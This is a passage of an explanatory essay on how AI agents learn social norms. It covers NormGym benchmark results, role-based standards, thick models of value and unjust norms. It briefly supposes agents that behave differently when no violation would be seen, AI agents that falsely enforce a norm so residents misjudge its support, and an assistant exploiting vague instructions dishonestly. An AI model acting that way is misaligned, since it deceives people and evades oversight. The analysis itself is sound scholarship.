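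The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on customs it already knows. Twelve restrict where agents may go, 11 restrict how or when they may move, 16 govern the shape of queues, and 11 govern who gets a seat or uses a door. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final belief in new episodes, some in the same layout and some in an unfamiliar one. In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm.

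The table gives results for the familiar layout. Success in the last column requires both goals and no violations.

| Agent | Goals completed | Task completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% |
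| Planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed nine-tenths of its goals, but it finished the whole task without violating a norm in less than a quarter of its attempts. It never succeeded with norms about how or when to move. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well once it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering it. Performance fell only slightly in unfamiliar layouts, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3 percent, so an agent that has learned a norm can apparently use it elsewhere.

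Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. The table counts only the best attempt at each, so the human figure overstates how well a typical person did. Li and colleagues included it mainly to confirm that people could solve the tasks.

The models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and seeing sanctions. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly anything from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after getting a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

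This weakness would matter a lot on the drummer's street, where almost all the evidence is compliance. In every NormGym learning episode, at least one other agent breaks the norm. On a street where nobody drums, a robot that learns mainly from its own mistakes would have to drum and wake the neighbours before it learned the norm.

Training helped only a little when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Training on both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 percent. Training only on choosing actions raised it to only 2.0 percent, and training only on judging gave no improvement. Even the best version hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. Larger models might benefit more from the training.

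Learning norms in real communities would be harder in some ways, because the norms change and disapproval may be delayed, private or ambiguous. But many real norms are familiar or have a purpose that an agent could work out, which would make them easier to learn. Because NormGym punishes every violation immediately, it also can't distinguish an agent that follows the norm from one that only avoids red Xs, though the two would behave differently where nobody would see a violation.

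### Standards for a role

An AI system that can learn local norms still needs a way to decide which to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy whatever its user prefers. An AI tutor and an AI letting agent would follow different standards because they have different responsibilities.

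The drummer and the neighbours might agree that the household robot may make any noise nobody but the drummer can hear. That standard would allow drumming in the soundproof building and forbid the overnight recording, and nobody would have to work out how much of the drummer's restraint was fear. An assistant that rents out flats could refuse to exclude minority applicants even if the landlord sincerely wanted them excluded, because fair treatment would be part of its role.

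The proposal is strongest when a person's own preferences give no clear answer. If someone wants different things at different times, a system that tries only to satisfy preferences has to decide which ones count. The system's role can offer guidance, as a good doctor's role does when a patient keeps changing their mind. But the parties still have to agree on the role's standards, and they may negotiate under the same pressures that distorted their choices. For example, a woman who wants a job may not say so at a meeting that sets the standard for household assistants.

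In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that systems also need a richer record of why people choose as they do. Someone who puts career before relationships produces the same preference data whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. The authors propose "thick models of value", which would distinguish values from things like addictions and passing fads and represent the reasons that connect values to choices. The paper leaves open which values people should hold.

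In Moral Graph Elicitation, an existing method, people describe what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. One example concerns how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might begin with a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". They then answer further questions about what they would pay attention to in the conversation, such as whether a reply is compassionate.

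An interviewer could find out whether the drummer's main consideration is "someone might be asleep" or "people will talk about me", which a single score of -5 doesn't show. Concern for sleepers would still be a reason for the robot to keep quiet on the street, but neither consideration would matter in the soundproof room. Concern for sleeping neighbours is also the more respectable answer, so a frightened drummer might well give it. The method therefore needs the same privacy as any other survey. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

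### When the norm is the problem

The most serious objection to learning norms is that many are unjust, like the one that keeps the first woman at home or one that makes landlords turn away minority tenants. The case of the blue berries shows that norm-learning agents can also settle on something none of them wants.

Some NormGym norms restrict which door or seat an agent may use based on its social group. In the simulation, the groups differ only in shirt colour, so nobody is harmed. But an agent that scored perfectly would have learned to obey segregation rules by watching who gets punished. The benchmark is designed to measure only whether an agent can learn a norm, not whether the norm is good.

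Machines could also make a bad norm harder to change. In Kuran's example of ten people, lowering one person's threshold to 10 percent let a single dissenter set off a cascade of nine. If the street also had ten AI agents that always voiced support for the existing rule, and residents counted them as part of the street, the first dissenter would be one voice in 20, or 5 percent. That is below the 10 percent threshold, so no one else would join. Agents that also scolded dissenters would discourage dissent further, and false enforcement could make residents believe that the norm had more support than it does.

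Supporters of norm learning can reply that an agent can learn a norm without obeying it. Oldenburg and Tan's framework represents the two separately, so a designer could let an agent learn a rule and set the penalty for breaking it to zero. An assistant could then warn the woman that her neighbours may disapprove, tell her that most of them privately don't mind, and help her apply for the job. An assistant that ignored the norm could expose her to a sanction without warning.

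The supporters also don't want machines to follow every norm the machines find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for standards that the people affected have agreed to. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper calls for democratic control over the institutions that classify behaviour. One of the skills it lists as necessary for an agent is telling a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. These conditions would rule out many unjust norms, but they also bring back the difficulty Harsanyi and Goodin had with preferences, because someone has to decide who counts as affected and what makes an agreement fair.

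### Whether better preference learning is enough

A defender of preference learning can argue that both robots in the opening example failed because their models were too simple, and that fixing them doesn't require a new theory of norms. The robot in the soundproof building was too confident about the drummer's taste, and the robot on the street had no information about the neighbours.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot in the soundproof building thinks a drummer is equally likely to have a taste of 10 or -5. Playing without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-5) = 2.5. If the robot asks first, it plays only if the drummer's taste is 10, which is worth 5 on average. Subtracting 0.5 for the nuisance of asking still leaves 4.5, so the robot should ask.

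Data on more people would help on the old street. If the robot learned both the drummer's private tastes and those of the ten households, it would calculate 10 - 20 = -10 and stay quiet. In the soundproof room, the neighbours would lose nothing, so the robot would play. This method can also resist an unjust norm. If a town disapproves of working wives but the neighbours don't privately mind, the disapproval would carry no weight of its own.

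Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some of this. They describe reward functions that change with context, which could be done by learning a separate score for each value and adjusting the weights. They also consider it a partial solution to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Edelman and colleagues concede that preferences can technically represent norm-following, for example by making a person's strategy depend on the norm. Part of the dispute is therefore about which representation is more practical. A rule such as "no noise that others can hear after ten" takes less data to learn than the tastes of everyone within earshot, and people can read it and argue about it.

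But preferences don't always determine what to do. In the berry game, an agent that knew everyone's tastes still wouldn't know whether to plant red or green, because that depends on what the others are planting. A preference learner can handle this by predicting other people's behaviour and reactions, but then it has to learn the norm anyway, as a fact about the world.

Uncertainty also helps only if the system considers the right possibilities. A robot whose model has no term for sanctions can become almost certain that the drummer dislikes drumming, and it will have no reason to ask. If it does ask, it should ask when the neighbours can't hear the answer.

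Data from a wider range of settings can even make the choice harder. A learner with all the die-roll results could predict very well how honest people would be under each interface. But an assistant that fills in someone's expense claims would still have to decide whether to be as honest as that person would be when filling them in without help, or as dishonest as their vague instructions allow.
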